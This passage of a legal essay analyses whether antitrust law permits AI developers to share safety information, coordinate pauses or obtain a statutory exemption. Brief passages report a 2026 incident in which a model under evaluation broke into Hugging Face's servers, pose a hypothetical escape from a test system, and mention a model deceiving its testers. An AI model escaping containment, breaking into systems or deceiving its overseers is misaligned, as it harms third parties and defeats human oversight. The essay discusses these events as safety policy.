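Pricing software may use rivals' rents to calculate a landlord's rent without showing them to him. The Justice Department sued RealPage, the best-known seller of such programs, in 2024 and agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, RealPage could not use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, and could train its models on such data only if the data were at least a year old. It would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. As with Agri Stats, the settlement needed a judge's approval and did not produce a ruling on the merits.

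Appeals courts have started to rule on shared pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program. The guests who sued were no longer claiming that the hotels pooled confidential data through it. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, about casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The guests alleged that the hotels fed confidential pricing data into shared software, and the court held that this described a plausible conspiracy, which they still have to prove.

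Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, concludes from the two rulings that a claim survives if the program pools rivals' nonpublic data and fails otherwise. This is useful advice but slightly too simple, because hotels that promised one another to charge whatever a program recommended would be fixing prices even if it used only public data. The guide also quotes a Justice Department official's May 2026 warning that "software cannot launder collusion", which covers both situations.

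### What remains of the 1920s decisions

The Supreme Court has not overruled any of its four decisions of 1921 to 1925. Sotomayor, borrowing from an earlier Second Circuit opinion, said a judge should ask whether an exchange is more like the one in the hardwood case or the one in *Maple Flooring*.

Clarke's central ruling against the hardwood mills is still good law. Rivals who share detailed, current figures and urge one another to raise prices or hold back output can break Section 1 even without a signed agreement or fines for members who don't comply. Judges no longer accept his broader suggestion that genuine competitors would never disclose so much. Courts now treat heavy disclosure as evidence of a conspiracy and weigh it with the other evidence.

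*Maple Flooring* still protects associations that publish past figures without identifying anyone, provided the members do not agree on prices or output. The Court dropped Stone's requirement of some further concerted action in the box makers' case, and since *Gypsum* courts can no longer disregard market share, as he did with the members' 70 percent. Later judges have also described the flooring reports as less detailed than they were. Douglas called them a statistical report on average cost, and Sotomayor called them reports of average prices, but the weekly reports listed individual sales, at first with mill numbers. Twenty-two companies that exchanged such a list today would be in serious trouble, although publishing the statistics would help them, so a lawyer who relies on *Maple Flooring* now is relying mostly on the later descriptions.

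The Court has since adopted the main point of Brandeis's dissent, that sharing information is not in itself a restraint. *Antitrust Implications of the Exchange of Price Information Among Competitors*, a law review comment on the box makers' case, opened by quoting both him and Holmes on the value of knowledge in trade. His concern for openness became a stricter requirement when the sugar refiners had to make their statistics readily available to buyers. The box makers' case rejected his rule about coercion. His argument that the law should not push small firms into mergers never became a defense under Section 1, though 365 scattered mills would have a better argument today than in 1921 because courts following *Gypsum* consider market structure.

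## Does the reasoning support safety sharing among AI developers?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, already share some safety information with each other. There are only a few of them, and they compete largely on what their models can do and how soon they release them. An agreement among them could therefore hurt customers even if it didn't cover prices.

### What the developers share now

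The main channel for safety sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement among its members to exchange safety information voluntarily. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that the public knew very little about how this worked. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the members exchange only technical warnings or something closer to business plans.

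Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed signs that Chinese laboratories use large-scale distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of another developer's model. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it.

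OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released and published the results. Felstead suggested in a March 2026 article for Lawfare that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have kept them from testing unreleased models. Either company could have run many of the same tests as an ordinary customer, so each probably learned little about the other's plans.

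In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish. The report gave no details of what the companies had told each other.

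The legality of such talks depends on those details. Two hypothetical exchanges, an incident report and a release preview, show how much they matter.

### An incident report

Suppose a developer is testing a model on an isolated system, and the model finds a flaw, gets out and breaks into another company's servers. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI model under evaluation hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the hypothetical case, the developer warns the victim at once and repairs the flaw. A month later it sends every other developer an account of what happened, why, and how it fixed the problem, and sixty days after that it publishes the same account. Such reports are voluntary, and a developer that stays silent loses nothing.

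Justice Clarke could think of no honest reason for a hardwood mill to show its rivals its customers and prices. An AI developer has an obvious reason to report an accident. Its rivals probably test their models on similar systems with similar flaws, and an accident at any of them could injure outsiders and damage the whole industry's reputation. An accident report also contains nothing like Gadd's advice. If the developer added that everyone should hold back larger models for a while, a court would have a written plea for restraint and would look for other reports showing who had followed it.

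Clarke also objected that the Plan's reports went only to sellers, and for its first sixty days the incident report likewise goes only to developers. The delay is reasonable because publishing a working escape route before the other developers have closed it would help anyone who wanted to use it. The 1936 sugar ruling leaves room for this, because it let refiners withhold confidential matters that were no proper concern of buyers. But the reason for the delay applies only until the repairs are finished. A developer that kept the report from the public for two years while its rivals read it would be acting much more like the hardwood secretary.

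Brandeis would not have objected to the report, and he might have preferred it to the Forum's arrangement. He worried that small mills knew less than large ones, and a startup without a large safety staff is in much the same position. The Forum's members include no startups, nor do they include SpaceXAI, one of the leading developers.

An accident report fits Stone's rule in *Maple Flooring* because it describes a past event and commits no one to do anything. The flooring makers' mill numbers were dangerous because they could identify a firm that had cut its price, exposing it to punishment by rivals. Naming a developer that failed to contain its model is different because its rivals have no common price to defend by punishing it. Its customers might punish it, though, so a neutral body could reasonably remove the name to encourage reporting.

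Rivals who read a report of an accident with an unreleased model still learn that the model exists, roughly how capable it is, and perhaps that it will be late. The developer can leave out the model's name, scores and schedule without making the fix less useful.

The other risk is that sharing every fix weakens the incentive to find one, because a developer that spends heavily on safety gains less advantage over a careless rival if the rival gets the results for free. This matters where business customers choose a model partly for its reliability. It matters less for escapes and break-ins, because their victims are often not the developer's customers, so competition for customers does little to protect them.

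### A release preview

Suppose instead that four developers privately tell one another how their next models, identified by name, scored on tests of hacking, biology and general ability. Each also gives its planned release date.

A planned release date is a forecast, like the output estimates that Justice Clarke counted against the hardwood mills in 1921. Justice Stone's 1925 approval of sharing information about "past and closed transactions" does not cover it, because the developers have not yet sold the model. Justice Brandeis, dissenting in 1921, defended the mills' forecasts on the premise that 365 mills could not control the market, and four leading developers cannot rely on that premise.

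A developer may announce its release date to everyone, so that customers can plan around it. The sugar refiners likewise kept the right to announce future prices publicly. The preview differs because only rivals learn the date.

Even without an agreement, developers will probably act on a preview of their rivals' releases. A developer that learns nobody will release anything better for six months can postpone its own model and keep selling the old one at the same price. A developer that learns a rival will release a much stronger model in eight weeks may cut short its safety tests to release first, which makes accidents more likely.

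Part of the preview has safety value. If a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, other developers should know that models of its kind can do this. A government institute or an independent evaluator could collect the scores and issue a warning without names or dates. The warning would provide little anonymity, because each of the four developers could rule itself out and guess among the other three. A group of four would also have fallen short of the five-provider minimum in the old health-care safety zones. But a warning about a dangerous capability reveals much less about a developer's business than a release date does.

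The modern questions give the following results.

| Question for the judge | Incident report | Release preview |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rivals agree on prices or output? | No | Not expressly, but the dates would make it easier |
| Did they agree to exchange information? | Yes, if each expects reports in return | Yes |
| Could they move the market together? | Yes, if the leading developers take part | Yes |
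| What did they exchange? | A past event and its repair, later public | Private plans for a named product |
| Does the harm outweigh the benefit? | Probably not | Probably, since a neutral evaluator could give the warning without the dates |

### Few developers, with stakes in one another

The incident report covers past events, is open to the public and involves no enforcement, the features that helped the flooring makers most. Those features carry over to AI fairly well, but the structure of the hardwood trade does not.

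Frontier developers have some outside rivals, but far fewer than the hardwood mills had. Meserole testified that models from abroad now match American ones after four to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. A group that held back its best models for a year would probably lose customers to these rivals. A delay of two or three months would be much safer for the group but would still harm customers.

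The leading developers are also less independent of one another than the mills were. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. All four belong to the Forum. A company that profits from its rival's success has less reason to undercut it, and may need less persuasion to slow down.

The same article warns that developers that jointly decide how safe a model must be before release can influence whether a competitor's model reaches the market. The cases of the 1920s hardly address this danger. In the hardwood case, for example, a mill outside the Plan could sell its oak without the association's permission. The article overstates how far the developers have gone when it describes a web of mutual obligation, since the Forum's announced sharing is voluntary. But its warning would apply to any exchange that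 grew into a common standard for release.

### Evaluation results and a slower pace

A pacing agreement is a commitment among developers to slow the development or release of more capable models. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examined the most detailed proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this proposal, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They would all investigate the danger and resume work once their models met agreed safety thresholds.

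Evaluation results could also show whether everyone was keeping to the slower pace. With four developers, and a dollar next month worth 99 cents today, the detection-lag condition requires

0.99^T ≥ 1 − 1/4,

so the agreement can last if members discover cheating within about 29 months. Quarterly reports would be nearly ten times as fast as necessary. But four developers could use the same reports to enforce a slowdown for profit, in which they sold their old models for longer and spent less on training new ones.

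The formula assumes that once rivals discover a cheat, he never earns a profit again. A developer that broke a pacing agreement might instead gain a lead that nobody could take back. Suppose he keeps a share s of the industry's profits forever after his rivals find out. By the same reasoning as before, honesty pays only if

d^T ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − s).

With four developers, the longest lag falls from 29 months to about 18 if the cheat keeps a tenth of the profits, and to about 6 if it keeps a fifth. If it keeps a quarter, which is what it earned by being honest, its rivals cannot punish it, so the longest lag is zero and even immediate discovery does not deter it.

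The formula also assumes that the cheat collects nearly all the industry's profits until he is discovered. A developer that secretly trains a better model earns nothing extra from it before release. The other three need to find out before it is too far ahead for them to catch up, whether that takes few months or many. Felstead cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow about 150-fold in 29 months.

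Nobody knows how long such a lead would last. Anthropic wanted the option to pause because AI systems might come to design their own successors, and with such systems a small lead might keep growing. So far, followers have caught up quickly. By Meserole's account, American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and distillation helped cut that lead to 4 to 6 months. A cheat would be much easier to deter if its lead disappeared in half a year.

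Scores are also weak evidence of cheating, because each developer chooses which models to test and report, and one training a forbidden model would leave it out. A pacing agreement would need outside auditors with access to developers' computers, much as Agri Stats had access to processors' accounts. Rivals can see an early release the same day, so they do not need scores to catch it. Exchanging scores would therefore help mainly to enforce limits on training, and only if an outsider could check that the list of models was complete.

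Felstead points out that a pause is legally difficult because the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make it work also prove that the developers had an agreement. The linseed oil makers' contract, which even Brandeis voted to condemn, contained all four.

A pause that each developer decided on independently would raise little concern, because nobody would have agreed to anything. Felstead also considers a version in which each developer signs a contract only with a common auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. He thinks this version is more defensible but notes that one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's products. The Atlantic City casino-hotels were sued even though they dealt through a common supplier.

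Rivals that formally agreed to pause would be promising to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn under the per se rule. Even under the rule of reason, a judge might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would produce shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

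Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI because its dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. AI differs from engineering only in degree here, since the people who drive over a bridge did not hire its engineer either. A stronger distinction is that the engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, dangerous or not, while a pause triggered by a failed test would apply only to models that had shown a specific danger.

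### The cybersecurity statement and the Act that followed

Some companies faced a similar problem when they were afraid to warn their competitors about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission responded with a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to a lawyers' analysis on Mondaq, the statement concerned technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, and not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

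The incident report is close to what the agencies had in mind, but the release preview is not, because a release date is a strategic plan.

The statement told companies how two federal agencies intended to act, but customers and state governments could still sue, and a court might find the statement persuasive without having to follow it. So Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. The Act exempts private companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. *Just Security* argues that the Act gave companies far more certainty, though it may not have changed much about what was legal.

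The 2015 Act covers ordinary cybersecurity. A developer could probably use it to share the details of a hacking technique, but not to warn others that its model had learned to deceive the people testing it. There is also less general guidance now, because in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that follows the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

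- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help in making or using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
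- vulnerability to unauthorized access that creates one of them or benefits a hostile state.

Companies could exchange information about these risks, or help each other reduce them, if they did so in good faith and only for that purpose. For the same purpose, they could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. Such agreements go well beyond the cybersecurity precedent, since the 2014 statement concerned warnings and the 2015 Act concerned warnings and assistance.

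The sponsors emphasize the safeguards, and Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) called the bill "narrowly tailored". A company relying on the exemption would have to prove its good faith and purpose. A company receiving information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a coordinated delay likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies had acted honestly.

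The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that would stay illegal. But the bill's clause preserving those prohibitions refers only to exchanges of information. It does not mention agreements to delay or limit AI, where the danger of a boycott or a divided market is greater. The exclusive-purpose test might catch such abuses, but extending the clause to those agreements would be safer.

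The treatment of notices is a larger weakness. Companies would not need the Justice Department's approval or have to wait for an answer, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The department would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers would not learn that the developers had agreed to hold back a model, let alone why. Secrecy makes sense for a vulnerability that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for the fact that four companies have agreed to postpone their products.

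The incident report would probably qualify, because a model that escapes from a test system has reduced its developer's ability to contain it. A report about a chatbot that gave harmful medical advice would not fall under any of the six risks, though existing law would probably allow it. The developers could defend sharing the hacking and biology scores in the preview. They would struggle to prove that they exchanged general-ability scores and release dates exclusively for security, unless the dates were part of a delay they had reported.

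*Just Security* offers the best example in favor of protecting delays. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine new models before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but none wants to lose ground to the others by doing so alone. The writers are from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill, and they argue that its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Their example also suggests that if the government needs 90 days, Congress can simply require 90 days of every developer, without any agreement among rivals.

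AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, lists one cosponsor for the bill and no action after its introduction. *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, at wtfvote.us, places it with the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's late-August copy of the bill's record showed no roll-call votes.

The sponsors' allies also tried other routes. In June Representative Bob Latta, who later led the House version with George Whitesides, offered similar language in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. His text protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, while the July bill expressly protects agreements to delay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in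 the year. The exemption had a better chance in the defense bill because Congress treats that bill as must-pass legislation.

### Whether the developers need a waiver

Most of the public argument began with an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on September 12, 2026, urging the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate talks among the developers "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The Associated Press quoted both men in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

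Amodei asked for permission to talk, which would not by itself make a joint slowdown legal. In his answer, Altman did not claim that a slowdown would be legal without an exemption. Others understood the industry to be asking for much more. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Much of the later disagreement was about which of these two requests the companies had made.

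Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on September 15 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. An exemption alone would not protect them much, because newcomers gain ground when the leaders slow down. The leaders would also need rules that newcomers could not afford to follow, which is why Ferguson mentioned regulation too. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also thought a waiver might do harm.

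Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more open, saying on September 17 that the department was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He added that any developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one.

Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed special treatment. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products and "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said developers did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work did not need an exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it.

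On incident reports, the officials are probably right. But a company's lawyers have to consider what a private plaintiff might do as well as what a court would eventually decide. *Just Security* quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that without guidance, the developers' lawyers would allow almost no contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. Evan Miller, a practicing lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves the companies more room than the debate suggests. That may be true of planned projects, but a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw cannot wait months for the agencies to answer a formal request.

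The harshest critics, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed that the companies structure their safety talks properly until Washington provided real leadership. Their charge about motives is hard to prove. The developers would save money if they could stop racing one another, and they also have good reason to fear an accident, so either motive would explain their support for a slowdown. The antitrust question depends more on what the developers exchange than on their motives.

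Felstead wants protection for safety work but rejects a general exemption for AI companies. He asks the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers it the least likely solution soon. Such a law is a sound answer to the antitrust problem, but Congress would still have the difficult job of choosing the thresholds.

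The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies. One objected that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars judges from weighing safety against competition at all, and that letting them do so would invite other excuses. Another said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

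AI developers were still waiting for guidance. The agencies had opened a public inquiry on new collaboration guidelines in February and stopped taking comments in May. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as in progress.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, the day after Woodward offered the developers a meeting, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers nationwide. They claim the companies agreed, mostly on September 12, to slow their progress, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They argue that a slower pace makes their subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI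 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what they say the companies promised one another, not to the companies' asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

Like Gadd's letters, the public statements urge competitors to hold back. But Gadd wrote to members who received detailed reports of one another's sales. The executives spoke in public and, as far as anyone has reported, named no dates or limits and threatened no penalties. Clarke might have inferred an agreement from four leaders endorsing the same restraint on the same day. Stone would have wanted more evidence, and a judge today will ask whether the alleged facts make an agreement plausible.

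The private talks may matter more than the essay. Lehane said on September 15 that the companies had been meeting for several weeks, so the talks began before Amodei published the essay. The plaintiffs' lawyers will want the records. Descriptions of accidents and their repairs will help the companies, but any release dates in the records could supply the evidence of coordination that the public statements lack.

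The subscribers would also have to prove a loss. A developer whose own system breaks out of a test has an independent reason to delay a model, and it will be hard to distinguish that delay from one the companies arranged together. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on November 8, listed the suit among the quarter's new cases.
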